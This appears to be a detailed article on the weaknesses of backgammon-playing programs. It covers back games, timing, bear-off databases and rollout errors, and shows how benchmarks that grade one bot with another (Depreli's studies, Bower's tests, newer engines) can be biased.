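In January 2000, Woolsey asked whether some of the new theory consisted of "self-fulfilling prophecies". The bots favored races and quick attacks over priming games and back games, perhaps because those plans were better or only because the bots played them better. A bot that handles back games badly will lose them in training and learn to avoid them, and its rollouts will then seem to confirm that choice. In the 1995 newsgroup discussion, Anthony Wuersch had similarly worried that a network training against itself ends up facing only its own preferred style.

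Copying the bots could add to the problem. A player who stops slotting gets less practice at the back games that follow from it, and may then actually do worse with the slot than with the split. Woolsey thought "the jury is still out".

If the objection is right, a bot that plays the suspect positions better should rate plans that lead to back games higher than before and the others about the same. This happened with the opening 2-1. A later comparison, using Walter Trice's *Backgammon Boot Camp*, is more direct. Trice began writing the book in 2001, using Snowie 3. Fortuitous Press' errata for it list 26 positions where eXtreme Gammon 2 contradicts the printed answer, and 15 of them are in the chapter on back games. Eight of the 15 are doubling decisions, and in all eight the side playing the back game was stronger than Snowie's rollouts had indicated. If the old errors had been equally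 likely to go either way, the chance of all eight underrating that side would have been 1 in 256. The positions may have had features in common, which would make the true odds less extreme, but the errors clearly lean in the direction that Woolsey feared. In one of the eight, Trice had called Snowie's verdict "very surprising" but printed it anyway, and it was wrong by 0.169.

Comparing bots with different strengths could also help, without the wait. Woolsey considered TD-Gammon better at back games than Jellyfish 1.0, so TD-Gammon should have rated the slot more favorably. It did, putting the slot 0.018 behind where Jellyfish put it 0.034 behind, but the standard error on the Jellyfish figure alone is about 0.019, so the difference is too small to prove anything. A fair test would have needed much longer rollouts by both programs.

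Strong players could also have played the back-game side against the bot themselves, to see whether they did better than its rollout predicted. Dahl thought Jellyfish might be wrong by 0.2 in deep back games, and by the earlier figures for cubeless games, an error of that size would start to show after about 170 games. This method could never have settled how to play an opening 2-1, because detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 68,000 games.

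So Woolsey's suspicion was justified for back games, and the early bots did undervalue slotting. But correcting the bias did not restore the old theory. Robertie still narrowly preferred the split with a 5-1, and he called the slot with a 4-1 wrong by a substantial margin. Keith's rollouts also favored the split with a 4-1, but by only 0.009. He noted that the gap had been shrinking as the bots improved, and that the slot might one day come out ahead there too.

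## Positions the bots got wrong

Back games were the bots' best-known weakness, but experts also found that they misjudged routine positions and mishandled simple endings. A method that exposed one of these faults could miss another.

### Ordinary positions

After an online match, Woolsey had Snowie evaluate every decision with two rolls of lookahead (3-ply in Snowie's numbering), then ran rollouts to check the evaluations he doubted. To get an answer within a few minutes, he used only 72 games for each play, with variance reduction, one roll of lookahead (2-ply), a very narrow search and no doubling cube. Each game ran until it reached a position in Snowie's database of exact bear-off results.

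The rollout usually confirmed that Woolsey had made a mistake. Over a few weeks, though, he collected 21 decisions in which his choice came out better or about equal, and he published them in August 2001. Four were cube decisions and 17 were checker plays. The table shows five of the checker plays, with a positive number where Woolsey's play was better.

| Decision | Woolsey's play | Snowie's choice | Lead by evaluation | Lead by rollout |
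|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break an anchor or hold it | 22/18, 6/3 | 11/7, 6/3 | −0.089 | +0.111 |
| Bring out a back checker or hit loose | 21/15, 10/7 | 10/1* | −0.007 | +0.194 |
| Cover a blot or build a better prime | 9/2 | 8/3, 5/3 | −0.209 | +0.058 |
| Take a risk now or later | 14/10, 13/9(3) | 14/6, 13/5 | −0.022 | +0.092 |
| Split the back checkers or unstack the 6-point | 24/23, 13/8 | 13/8, 6/5 | −0.030 | +0.101 |

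Woolsey was ahead in the race and had the stronger home board. He broke the anchor with complete confidence, partly because Snowie had often rated running higher in similar positions. This time it rated holding the anchor higher, and the inconsistency made him suspicious. The rollout lowered the estimate for holding the anchor by 0.100 and raised the estimate for breaking it by 0.100. Similar plays tend to share errors, which then cancel in the comparison, but these two plays led to different kinds of game and their errors added up. Woolsey could not explain the errors, though he noticed that Snowie had also overrated the side with an anchor in another of his positions.

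In another position, Snowie rated making the 3-point 0.100 worse than a quiet play, but in the rollout it came out 0.041 better. He guessed that the network may have seen too few boards like this one, because White had given up the 6-point, which both sides still hold in most of the middle-game positions a network trains on. He could find nothing unusual in several of the other positions where the rollout reversed Snowie's ranking.

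We can't tell from the collection how often Snowie was wrong, because Woolsey checked only the verdicts he doubted and published only the ones that changed. Selecting reversals also selects lucky rollouts, especially with a sample as small as 72 games. Woolsey wrote that the 95% margin of error on a result was usually less than 0.05, which implies a margin of up to about 0.07 on the difference between two independent results. Only five of the 17 checker plays had a rollout lead that large. The 9/2 play did not, so it may not be better than 8/3, 5/3. But the gap between those two plays changed by 0.267 from the evaluation to the rollout, which luck is unlikely to explain. Longer rollouts would have separated the real reversals from the lucky ones, as long as the mistake was in Snowie's evaluation and not in how it played the rest of the game.

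Deeper search doesn't reliably find such errors. A player posting as appleorange... (2013), in *GnuBG rollout majorly disagrees 0-4 ply (am I doing it wrong?!)*, had passed a redouble in a seven-point match, and GNU Backgammon marked the pass as a very bad mistake. It did so at every depth from no lookahead to four rolls, with these estimates of the cost:

| Rolls of lookahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
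|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of passing | 0.363 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.212 |

The player still didn't believe it and tried a rollout, which reversed the verdict. Another player, Walt, ran 1,296 games with GNU Backgammon and found that taking was worse than passing by 0.161. eXtreme Gammon recommended passing at its Roller+ setting, which uses quick truncated rollouts, and its full rollout put the difference at 0.172. The two bots' rollouts were so close that passing was almost certainly right.

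*Rollout Techniques* (Dahl, 1995) notes that a correct evaluator gives the same equity with and without lookahead in every position, and that no other evaluator can do this if it scores finished games correctly. GNU Backgammon's estimates at five lookahead depths differed by up to 0.273, so most of them had to be wrong, even though they all led to the same decision. A user who looked only at the recommended action would have missed this sign of error.

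Some mistakes also remain after a rollout. Norm Wiggins based a book of problems on Jellyfish rollouts, and in one problem the rollout favored hitting on the 5-point and continuing to the 2-point with the same checker. Chow's notes on *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* give an eXtreme Gammon rollout of 5,184 games in which that play is 0.124 worse than 13/10, 6/5*. The better play leaves more blots but wins a gammon in about 27% of games, compared with 22% for the other. Without the Jacoby rule, under which gammons count extra only if someone has doubled, the gap is still 0.083, so the rule doesn't account for the disagreement. Rolling out more games with Jellyfish would have made the result more precise but still wrong, and it was corrected only with a stronger bot more than a decade later.

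Current programs still disagree in this way. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes a new open-source bot that learns entirely from self-play. With a 5-2 to play from the bar, its larger networks rate hitting with bar/20, 5/3* slightly above not hitting, and rollouts by a smaller version favor the hit by about 0.1. In eXtreme Gammon's rollouts, the hit is a blunder that loses at least 0.2. GNU Backgammon's rollout also favors not hitting, but only slightly. PureTD and eXtreme Gammon differ by about 0.3, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.15 or more. That two of the three bots rate the hit as worse is some evidence against it, but nobody has an exact answer to settle the question.

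### Timing and priming battles

Many of the errors that Woolsey could explain involved timing, which is how long a player can make harmless moves before having to break up useful points. An average roll moves a player a little over eight steps, so someone with 25 steps to spare can wait about three turns. After that, a strong position may collapse in a roll or two. A static evaluation has to account for that collapse while the position still looks strong.

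In GammOnLine in 2000, Woolsey gave an example of a mistake by each of the leading commercial bots, Jellyfish and Snowie. In the first, Jellyfish had a 1-1 to play against an opponent whose back checkers were trapped and whose home board would soon have to break. The right play was 9/7(2), which strengthened the block. The opponent's board posed little danger of an attack, but Jellyfish's static evaluation favored using two of the ones for other things, including a defensive anchor. Snowie got this position right. In the second, Snowie's static evaluation favored making the 1-point when the player urgently needed to move a back checker with 22/17, 5/1*, and Jellyfish was right. Both bots corrected themselves when they looked two rolls ahead, because the trouble was visible by then.

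Errors like these could still get into rollouts, which at that time mostly used static evaluations to choose moves. Woolsey thought they usually did little harm, because the particular position and roll had to come up and the errors would often cancel between the two plays being compared. He was more worried about the first roll for each side, before the games had spread out into different positions. He advised checking how the bot would play those rolls without lookahead. A user could do this in minutes, and it would catch mistakes that running thousands more games would not correct.

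Lookahead helped less when the collapse was further off. In one of the 2001 positions, Woolsey held five blocking points in a row and played 24/20, 15/13 to keep them. Even with two rolls of lookahead, Snowie rated that play 0.059 worse than 7/1, which broke the block to close another home-board point. The rollout put Woolsey's play ahead by 0.030. One roll later he faced the same choice, and Snowie again marked his play as an error, this time by 0.109, while the rollout put it ahead by 0.040. Neither rollout lead is conclusive with so few games, but the two positions do show that one misunderstanding can produce a run of marked errors, which a player could easily mistake for independent findings.

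Woolsey also attributed two of the larger reversals in the table to timing. Splitting the back checkers was urgent because the player was ahead in the race and would run out of waiting moves sooner than White. With the loose hit, Snowie's evaluation accounted for the extra gammons but apparently underestimated the danger that the player's other back checker would stay trapped while awkward rolls such as 4-4 and 3-3 broke up his own block.

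By 2019, programmers thought the bots' remaining weaknesses were in more extreme positions. The programmer Øystein Schønning-Johansen called the bots close to perfect in standard positions, in a mailing-list digest quoted in *"upgrade" your existing supervised learning approach* (Joseph, 2019). He thought they could still improve where a plan takes a long time to work, as in deep back games and rolling a prime a long way around the board.

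### Back games

Dahl acknowledged in 1995 that Jellyfish systematically underestimated deep back games with good timing. He expected this to harm its cube decisions but rarely its choice between moves.

In a 2001 cube decision, White doubled and Woolsey, who was playing a back game, took. Snowie's evaluation put White's cubeless equity at 0.601 and recommended passing. The rollout put it at 0.505, with taking better than passing by 0.141. An opponent who knew about this error could have doubled Snowie and won a point when it wrongly passed. Woolsey suspected that even this result underrated his side, because Snowie played back games considerably better with more lookahead than he had used for the rollout.

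In October 2000 Laury Chizlett asked a newsgroup whether the bots had shown the back game to be a faulty strategy. In the discussion that followed (Chizlett 2000, *Backgames*), Daniel Murphy answered that players didn't trust rollouts unquestioningly, especially with many checkers back or two primes facing each other. He posted a position in which one side held three points in the opponent's home board and trailed by 102 steps in the race. Snowie evaluated it as a double, rating waiting 0.076 worse, while Jellyfish recommended not doubling. Both estimated that the side leading the race would win more than 60% of the time. Chizlett thought that side was the underdog and would have answered a double by immediately redoubling. He asked, "And who's to tell me I'd be wrong?", and no one in the discussion could. Since the bots disagreed about doubling, at least one was wrong, but Murphy had already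 explained why their rollouts were poor evidence in positions like this.

### Why self-play left the gap

A network learns about the positions its own play produces, and bots that play back games badly learn to avoid them. The worst cases are rare among current bots. In Strehl's figures, about two money games per million reached a complicated back game that neither bot could evaluate reliably, and both kept redoubling until the stakes became enormous. Strehl capped every game at 128 points so that these few wouldn't distort the averages.

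Training PureTD from scratch takes about 250 million games. If runaway back games turned up at the same rate in training, there would be about 500 of them. The 300,000 games that Tesauro used to train one of his early networks would include less than one on average. These figures are rough illustrations, because an untrained network reaches strange positions more often than a good player does, though at that stage it also plays them almost at random.

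A network learns poorly from the few examples it does get. If neither side knows how to handle the position, the result measures its value under bad play. In a back game, the decisive shot may also come 20 turns after the choice that made it possible. With Tesauro's setting of λ = 0.7, a correction reaches a position ten turns earlier at under 3% of its strength. The network can still learn the connection by passing the information back over many games, but only if those games reach similar positions.

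In *GnuBG faring poorly in backgames*, Adams (2005) reported that he disagreed with a GNU Backgammon rollout of a back game, tried playing the position against the bot, and concluded that it was lost. He then played several hundred one-point matches against two online bots that he believed were running GNU Backgammon. He started from the Nackgammon position, which has more checkers back, and deliberately left blots for the bots to hit. Adams, who called himself "not a great player", won over 60% of the matches.

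With 300 matches, the standard error would be 2.9 percentage points, so 60% would be more than three standard errors above an even score. Ordinary matches hardly ever reveal a rare weakness, but a player can expose it quickly by steering nearly every game towards it. Adams kept his own count, and his result is a poor measure of GNU Backgammon's normal strength because of the altered start. He thought the program played normal back games well enough but had trouble when a very large number of checkers were back. He argued that more self-play wouldn't help because the program would be learning from games it played terribly.

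The doubling cube made the weakness more dangerous for money players. In an exchange with the GNU Backgammon developer Heled (2019), Timothy Chow explained how a person could beat a bot over a session. The person would lose game after game until they reached a favorable position in which the bot overrated its chances and kept raising the stakes. After a few redoubles, the person could win thousands of points and then protect the lead by passing every double. Chow guessed that the latest versions were still vulnerable, though less than earlier ones, and said somebody would have to test this.

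### Chow's game against eXtreme Gammon

Chow's main example came from a game he had played against eXtreme Gammon in 2015. He posted it to the GNU Backgammon mailing list in *Re: current development* (Chow, 2019), after another subscriber, Nikos Papachristou, described bots as very close to perfection. According to Chow, eXtreme Gammon made many obvious blunders. With a 2-2 it played 10/8, 6/4(3), a move he said wouldn't be among the top 50 choices of any halfway decent human player.

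A person made this judgment without a rollout, but GNU Backgammon's evaluation gave it some support. Michel (2019), who had worked on that program's training, replied with its three best plays using two rolls of lookahead: 18/16, 13/7* at +0.174; 10/4, 6/4 at +0.155; and 18/16, 10/4 at +0.136. eXtreme Gammon's move was not among them. Michel thought these plays were quite reasonable, and that either of the top two might be better than the play hitting two checkers that the others had been discussing.

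Papachristou argued that bots make up for occasional bad evaluations by searching deeper. Chow accepted that better settings had helped in this position but called the general claim "wildly optimistic". He offered an artificial position, a "superbackgame", in which one side has nearly everything back. All thirty checkers are in Black's home board:

```
 Black's point:     6     5     4     3     2     1
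 Checkers:         B5    W5    B5    W5    B5    W5
```

Chow predicted that a bot asked for the correct cube action would return nonsense at any setting. He also suggested giving White a solid prime from Black's 1-point to 7-point, with two black checkers elsewhere, and watching the bot try to roll the prime around the board. A person can judge the result without an equity estimate, because they can see the prime falling apart.

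Positions like these almost never arise, and Heled saw little reason for a bot to master them. He thought each position should count in proportion to how often it occurs in play, while Chow wanted correct play from any legal position. Heled then conceded that a bot for playing and a bot for analysis might have very different requirements. That difference matters because a position's rarity doesn't help a player who asks the bot about it. Chow had also pointed out, in a message reproduced in Joseph's digest, that a bot's verdict becomes less trustworthy as an ordinary position gets closer to a superbackgame. The unreliable region has no clear boundary, and the bot prints its numbers to three decimal places whether or not they are reliable.

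People didn't know the right answers either. Chow (2017) wrote in *AlphaZero* that nobody knew how to play close to optimally with nine checkers back and six others scattered around the board to contain two stragglers. An expert could recognize a ridiculous play in such a position but have no idea what the equity was.

Programmers have repaired part of the weakness. Chow confirmed a recollection that eXtreme Gammon's author could have made it much stronger in these positions, but only by making it worse at normal ones. Michel had more success with GNU Backgammon. For the 1.x versions, he started from plausible positions in which one side had to bring a block and six to ten distant checkers home against one or two stragglers. As he played them out, he added the positions reached by the old network's top two or three moves and by the two or three moves that looked most plausible to him. The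 two lists often had no moves in common. A few hundred of these positions substantially improved how the program rolled primes, without obviously harming its normal play. Doubting the network's moves was useful even without human expertise, because it led to training on positions that the network would have avoided. The runaway cubes in Strehl's games show that current bots have not fully overcome the weakness.

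### Bear-offs

Jellyfish's mistakes in the bear-off were much easier to identify. In *Inside Backgammon*, Kent Goulding described several positions in which it failed to take off a checker when it should have. According to Woolsey's GammOnLine article, Expert Backgammon was the weaker program overall but played these positions much better with its hand-written rules.

These errors distorted rollouts of positions that came well before the bear-off. Suppose a position often leads to a close race in which one side has its checkers piled up on low points and the other has them spread smoothly. Jellyfish rarely misplays the first side, because its moves are mostly forced. The second side has more choices, and Jellyfish sometimes wastes part of its roll. If that happened in one game in ten and reduced the second side's winning chance by 20 percentage points each time, the rollout would underrate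 that side by 2 percentage points, or 0.04 in equity. Rolling out more games wouldn't remove the bias, and the user might never look at the endings that caused it.

Later versions of Jellyfish used a database for bear-offs. This fixed the mistakes Goulding had found but introduced a smaller one, which Mounts tracked down in *J/F Bearoff database* (1998). For longer bear-offs, the database chose the move that would clear a player's checkers in the fewest rolls on average, without considering the opponent's position. That move can be wrong for a player who is so far behind that only a large double can win.

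Mounts found a position in an annotated match that Jellyfish played worse with its database on than with it off. X had all fifteen checkers left and a 6-3 to play, while O had ten checkers left. With the database on, Jellyfish played 8/2, 3/off. With it off, the network chose 8/5, 6/off, as the player in the match had. That play lets a 5-5 on the next turn remove four checkers instead of three. Egger, who wrote Snowie, supplied exact figures from a larger database: 8/5, 6/off wins 4.0% of the time and 8/2, 3/off wins 3.6%, a difference of 0.008 in equity.

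Dahl replied that Jellyfish switched to a more accurate method once both sides had six or fewer checkers. For longer bear-offs he had assumed, without researching it, that minimizing the average number of rolls couldn't lose much. Another participant had estimated that the loss from choosing the wrong double to play for could never exceed about 0.046, but that estimate left out gammons. In a case reported earlier, Jellyfish followed its database and did not bear off a checker, although the opponent was about to win on the next roll. It lost a gammon it could easily have saved, which doubled the loss.

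A database that covers both players' positions removes this problem because it can store the chance of winning directly. According to the GNU Backgammon manual, when a game in a rollout reaches a position in the program's two-sided database, the program can use the exact chance of winning. For those positions, the result doesn't depend on the network's evaluation or the number of games rolled out.

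## Grading one bot with another

Exact databases cover only the end of a game. To compare bots on earlier positions, players replaced the human referee with the strongest bot they had. The usual procedure was:

1. Record a series of games and ask every bot what it would do at each decision.
2. Keep the decisions on which the bots disagree.
3. Roll out the competing choices with the strongest program available.
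4. Work out how much equity each bot's choice loses compared with the best one, and add up each bot's losses.

Berger (2011), in *Deprelibenchmark 2010*, announced a file of about 5,000 such positions. In one, a player has a 4-3 to play and the best move is 24/21, 6/2. A bot that chooses 24/21, 13/9 loses 0.008 points, and one that chooses 8/1 loses 0.042.

The method needs far fewer games than a match because a bad play counts as lost equity even if lucky rolls follow. Berger's bot, BGBlitz, could go through the whole file in half an hour, while the 6,000 matches between several bots in an earlier contest took months of computing and still hadn't separated the leaders. But the totals are only as accurate as the rollouts, which include the referee's own mistakes in play.

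### Bower's test of Snowie and Jellyfish

In 2001 Bower graded a 19-point match he had just played against Snowie. Snowie took more than eight days to roll out its own decisions from the match, using 144 truncated games for each candidate move and 360 full games for each cube decision. By these rollouts, it had lost an average of 1.753 thousandths of a point per move. Bower then ran Jellyfish on the same positions, and its choices lost an average of 2.533 thousandths.

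These positions came from Snowie's match, so Bower repeated the test with three matches he had played against Jellyfish. Jellyfish lost 1.164 thousandths per move, and Snowie's choices would have lost 0.672. Snowie did better in both tests, but neither result was conclusive. Bower estimated a 95% margin of about 0.7 on each figure, which was probably too small because he had left out the 11 matches with the largest error rates.

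Snowie also graded the play in both tests. Bower expected its rollouts to favor any bot that played in a similar style, and made a "crude" guess that this lowered Jellyfish's measured error rate by about 0.5 thousandths in a typical seven-point match. The effect was presumably larger for Snowie, since the rollouts match its own style more closely. A bias of that size could account for much of the gap between the two bots.

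A result is more convincing when it goes against the likely bias of the bot doing the grading. In 1995, Bower compared programs on ten positions, using TD-Gammon's rollouts as the standard, and found that Jellyfish's evaluations with one roll of lookahead did better than TD-Gammon's own evaluations. Ten positions were too few to prove anything, but larger studies later produced results of the same kind.

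### Depreli's studies

*Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* summarizes two of these studies, both run by Michael Depreli. For the first, in 2005, Snowie 3.2 and GNU Backgammon 0.12 played 500 games against each other. Depreli found 626 positions in which at least one bot made an error of more than 0.029, and rolled them out with Snowie.

For the second, in 2010, Snowie 4 played 500 games against GNU Backgammon 0.14, and BGBlitz and eXtreme Gammon also analyzed the games. This time Depreli included errors of any size, which gave 4,903 decisions. A team of volunteers rolled them out with GNU Backgammon, using two rolls of lookahead. They stopped each rollout after 1,296 games, or sooner if the result was clear enough. The work took about six months.

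The table shows the total points lost by some of the programs. The last column comes from a 2012 update, in which volunteers rolled the positions out again with eXtreme Gammon 2. Roller+ is eXtreme Gammon's quick-rollout setting, and Roller++ is a stronger version of it.

| Program and setting | 2005, by Snowie's rollouts | 2010, by GNU's rollouts | 2012, by eXtreme Gammon 2's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
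| Jellyfish 3.5 | 28.674 | – | – |
| Snowie 4, two rolls of lookahead | 12.531 | 45.003 | – |
| GNU 0.14, two rolls | 11.009 | 42.417 | – |
| GNU 0.14, four rolls | – | 29.094 | – |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, two rolls | – | 35.689 | 31.228 |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, Roller+ | – | 16.354 | 13.303 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, Roller+ | – | – | 6.608 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, Roller++ | – | – | 4.232 |
| GNU's 2010 rollouts | – | used as truth | 6.339 |

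The 2010 totals are much larger than the 2005 ones because the second study included more bots and counted small errors, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

In both of Depreli's studies, the referee's rollouts ranked a rival program first. Snowie's rollouts ranked GNU 0.14 slightly ahead of Snowie 4, and five years later GNU's rollouts ranked eXtreme Gammon well ahead of GNU. A bias towards play similar to the referee's own would have made both results less likely.

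### GNU Backgammon's doubling fault

The 2010 study also exposed a fault in the program that had supplied the answers. This table breaks down GNU 0.14's losses by type:

| Rolls of lookahead | Checker plays | Missed doubles | Wrong doubles | Wrong takes | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.247 | 2.763 | 1.670 | 4.261 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 29.313 | 0.903 | 10.276 | 0.775 | 5.880 |
| 4 | 21.599 | 2.663 | 0.644 | 4.061 | 0.127 |

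With three rolls of lookahead, GNU moved its checkers better than with two, but it doubled far too readily and passed doubles it should have taken. A user who assumed that deeper search was always better would have gotten worse advice about the doubling cube.

When preliminary results appeared in October 2009, another contributor to GNU's mailing list called the pattern "just strange". Petch (2009), in *Bot comparison on BGonline*, suspected a bug and wondered whether the pattern was related to odd cube decisions players had already reported. Shaw (2015), in *Confused*, summarized the fault as overvaluing the doubler's position.

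The pattern of errors may arise because the network slightly underrates whoever is about to roll. A search of two or four rolls ends with the doubler about to roll, while a search of three ends with the opponent about to roll. The network would therefore underrate the doubler after an even number of rolls and overrate the doubler after an odd number. GNU's errors at two and four rolls do lean towards missed doubles and wrong takes, the opposite of its errors at three. eXtreme Gammon 1 showed a milder version of the same alternation.

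Philippe Michel reduced the fault when he retrained the networks. He told Heled (2013) that he had added a copy of each training position with the other player to roll. He had also trained the new networks on rollouts, whereas the old ones had learned from the previous generation's evaluations. In a table published by eXtreme Gammon, the new version's losses from wrong doubles are 1.814 with three rolls of lookahead and 1.270 with two. These figures come from eXtreme Gammon's rollouts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the drop from 10.276 is so large that the change of grading bot is unlikely to explain it.

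GNU's rollouts could reveal the fault because the volunteers had run them with two rolls of lookahead. If they had used three rolls for the cube decisions, the fault would have affected the answers too.

It is less clear how well the benchmark predicts match results. In eXtreme Gammon's table, the retrained GNU loses 16.775 points with three rolls of lookahead and 20.951 with two, so three should now be better. But in the discussion with Shaw, a user called Lucas reported that the two-roll setting had won 55% of 3,000 five-point matches against the three-roll setting, apparently with the new networks. Shaw doubted that 3,000 matches were enough, but 55% would be more than five standard errors above an even score, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The report was informal, though, and Lucas later gave the number of matches as 5,000. In *Confused*, Petch (2015) replied that nobody knew whether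 Depreli's results carried over to general play.

### Checking the old answers

The 2012 rollouts used stronger settings than the 2010 ones and continued until the statistical error was below 0.005. They also allowed GNU's rollouts to be graded like any other contestant. Wherever GNU's rollouts had favored a play that the new ones rated lower, the difference counted as a loss. GNU's rollouts lost 6.339 points in total, compared with 4.232 for Roller++. By the new standard, Roller++, a setting that players could use for routine analysis, was more accurate than GNU's rollouts, which had taken a team of volunteers six months.

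The 6.339 points average only about 0.0013 per decision over 4,903 decisions, so most of the old answers were right or nearly right. They were good enough to show that eXtreme Gammon 1 was better than Snowie 4, but not to compare the best programs of 2012. Where an old answer was wrong, a bot lost points for finding the right play, so even a perfect bot would have appeared to make mistakes.

The comparison is partly circular. The figure of 6.339 measures how far two sets of rollouts disagree, and the calculation counts the whole difference as GNU's error. If GNU's rollouts had been the standard, eXtreme Gammon's would have lost points instead. The article on Depreli's studies acknowledges that the new rollouts contain errors and says only that "presumably" most of the difference came from the old ones. Roller++ also had an advantage because it used the same network as the rollouts used to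 grade it.

Even so, there are two good reasons to think the new answers were better. First, eXtreme Gammon had already beaten GNU by GNU's own rollouts before anyone used it as the referee in these studies. Second, the change of referee also lowered the total for BGBlitz, which Berger developed separately. BGBlitz had come last in 2010, mainly because of its cube decisions, and Berger then fixed a weakness in them. According to its developer's release notes, BGBlitz (2025), the improved version lost 43.4 points on the 2010 benchmark with two rolls of lookahead and 37.5 with three. eXtreme Gammon's table, which uses the new rollouts, gives 37.5 and 32.5 for the same version. BGBlitz's total therefore fell by five to six points, while eXtreme Gammon 1's totals fell by three to five, so the new referee did not favor its own predecessor. More accurate answers would lower both programs' totals,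 because neither would still lose points for correct plays.

### Rechecking a book of Jellyfish rollouts

Switching to a different bot also changed some of the answers that players had studied. Chow entered every problem from Wiggins's book into eXtreme Gammon 1. When its Roller+ setting indicated a possible error, a friend ran a full rollout with version 2. Chow's notes, *Wiggins’s Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, list ten notable disagreements among well over a hundred problems.

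In problem 89, Jellyfish's rollout favored running a back checker with 22/16, 8/3. Wiggins suspected that most good players would choose 8/3, 7/1. eXtreme Gammon's rollout ranked that play first and Jellyfish's choice sixth, 0.078 behind. Jellyfish's choice wins about 3% more games, but it loses a gammon in nearly 23% of games, compared with under 6% for 8/3, 7/1. Readers who trusted the book would have given up a better move that they might have found themselves.

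Problem 14 shows a different kind of mistake. Wiggins had not mentioned 13/7, 9/8, which was the best play in eXtreme Gammon's rollout, 0.039 ahead of the next. A rollout compares only the plays that someone chooses to include, so Jellyfish might have ranked this one first if it had been included. In a problem where Jellyfish had rated two plays equal, the new rollout separated them by 0.044. Wiggins also suggested in passing that one position was not a double, but according to the new rollout, failing to double there loses 0.121.

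There may be more than ten disagreements, because Chow had full rollouts run mainly where Roller+, eXtreme Gammon's quick setting, indicated a problem. If Roller+ and Jellyfish's rollout made the same mistake, Chow would usually have had no reason to request a full rollout.

### Mistakes that produce no disagreement

Depreli's studies had the same weakness. If every bot chooses the same wrong play, the position never enters the benchmark and no bot loses points. Even if someone added the position, the referee's rollout would probably repeat the mistake.

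In the extreme case, a bot grades itself. In 2015 Michael Brennan, whom GNU Backgammon rated a beginner, beat it 13–6 and asked the mailing list how he could have won when the program had rated its own play "supernatural" and found no errors. Shaw answered that GNU had used itself as "the best judge of perfection". He said some errors would appear if Brennan had it play at one level and analyze at a higher one.

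Using several bots reduces this problem, but most decisions still go unchecked. Maik Stiebler converted the 2010 totals into average losses per decision, and his averages imply that the 500 games contained about 38,500 decisions. The volunteers rolled out 4,903 of them. The other 33,600 or so, about seven in eight, counted as correct because the bots agreed. The bots were surely right in most of these cases. But if they had all made the same 0.05-point mistake in 1% of them, each would have lost another 17 points, more than the total loss recorded for eXtreme Gammon 1 at Roller+.

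These hidden losses would not change the ranking, because a mistake every bot makes adds the same amount to every total. The benchmark is therefore much better for ranking bots than for measuring how close any of them is to perfect play.

Bots share some mistakes. Mike Corbett asked Phil Simborg to test two other programs on ten positions from Corbett's book that Snowie got wrong. eXtreme Gammon 1 did better than Snowie on nine, but GNU Backgammon did better on only six. A benchmark that compared only Snowie and GNU could have missed some of Snowie's errors on the other four. Adding a bot helps if it makes different mistakes from the others.

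The results can also depend on which games the positions come from. Depreli's positions all came from games between bots, which tend to avoid back games. Some players thought Snowie played back games better than its rivals, and the article on the studies acknowledges that positions from human games might have favored it. Berger likewise warned that the choice of positions and the rollout method could make the results deviate from the "truth", but considered the benchmark far better than anything before it.

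### The current engines

Programmers are still releasing stronger bots. In February 2026, a beta version of BGBlitz introduced a network that its developer called the first new superhuman backgammon AI of the decade. By the developer's own figures in BGBlitz (2026), the network averaged a performance rating of 0.42 over 20 five-point matches when looking two rolls ahead, and 0.29 when looking four ahead. A performance rating is 500 times the average equity lost per unforced decision, so 0.42 means losing less than a thousandth of a point per decision.

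At least four other strong engines appeared in 2026, according to Strehl. Three have documented training methods (Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN), and all three learned from GNU Backgammon's evaluations or rollouts after training by self-play alone stalled at a lower level. Such an engine can become stronger than GNU and still inherit some of its mistakes, so its agreement with GNU about a position is weak evidence that both are right.

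When two engines are close in strength, even 1,000 matches may not show which is better. In *New Release*, a discussion started by Backgammon-NN's developer (Whittington, 2026), a tester named Mark Young reported that Backgammon-NN beat GNU by 514 to 486 in eleven-point matches. The 95% range for its winning rate was 48.3% to 54.5%, so either program could be the stronger one. GNU's rollouts wouldn't be a neutral way to decide, because Backgammon-NN's current network was trained on 22.5 million positions that GNU had evaluated.

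Strehl's self-taught bot, PureTD, is fast enough without lookahead to play millions of games. This allows a check on the referee that doesn't depend on any bot's opinion. Strehl had Roller++ grade PureTD and GNU, and also had the two programs play each other:

| Program | Performance rating by Roller++ (lower is better) | Points per game against PureTD without lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| GNU, no lookahead | 2.21 | −0.085 |
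| GNU, one roll of lookahead | 1.25 | −0.027 |
| PureTD, no lookahead | 0.80 | – |
| GNU, two rolls of lookahead | 0.51 | +0.021 |

The first two results come from ten million games each and the last from two million. The search settings for GNU at two rolls differed slightly between the ratings and the games. The ratings and the games put the players in the same order. This is strong evidence that Roller++ measures overall strength well, at least at this level, but not that it evaluates any particular position correctly.

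For the very best settings, the choice of referee can decide the result. The playing site Backgammon Galaxy says it has made GNU's engine more than seven times faster, which allows longer rollouts. To test it, the company took 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered and estimated the equity of each with and without a double. It then measured how far the estimates from various bots differed from full rollouts by eXtreme Gammon and by GNU. These are the developer's own figures, in thousandths of a point:

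| Setting | Average difference from eXtreme Gammon's rollouts | Average difference from GNU's rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GNU, four rolls of lookahead | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| eXtreme Gammon, three rolls of lookahead | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Galaxy's GNU Deep Rollout | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| eXtreme Gammon, Roller++ | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| GNU's full rollouts | 17.0 | 0 |

By eXtreme Gammon's rollouts, Roller++ is clearly more accurate than Galaxy's Deep Rollout. By GNU's rollouts, the Deep Rollout is slightly more accurate.

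The full results also allow a rough estimate of the bias that Bower had to guess at. BGBlitz's estimates were usually about 2 thousandths closer to GNU's rollouts than to eXtreme Gammon's. Estimates from GNU's own settings were 4 to 8 thousandths closer, so GNU's rollouts seem to favor them by roughly 2 to 6 thousandths. eXtreme Gammon's rollouts showed no similar bias toward eXtreme Gammon's own settings.

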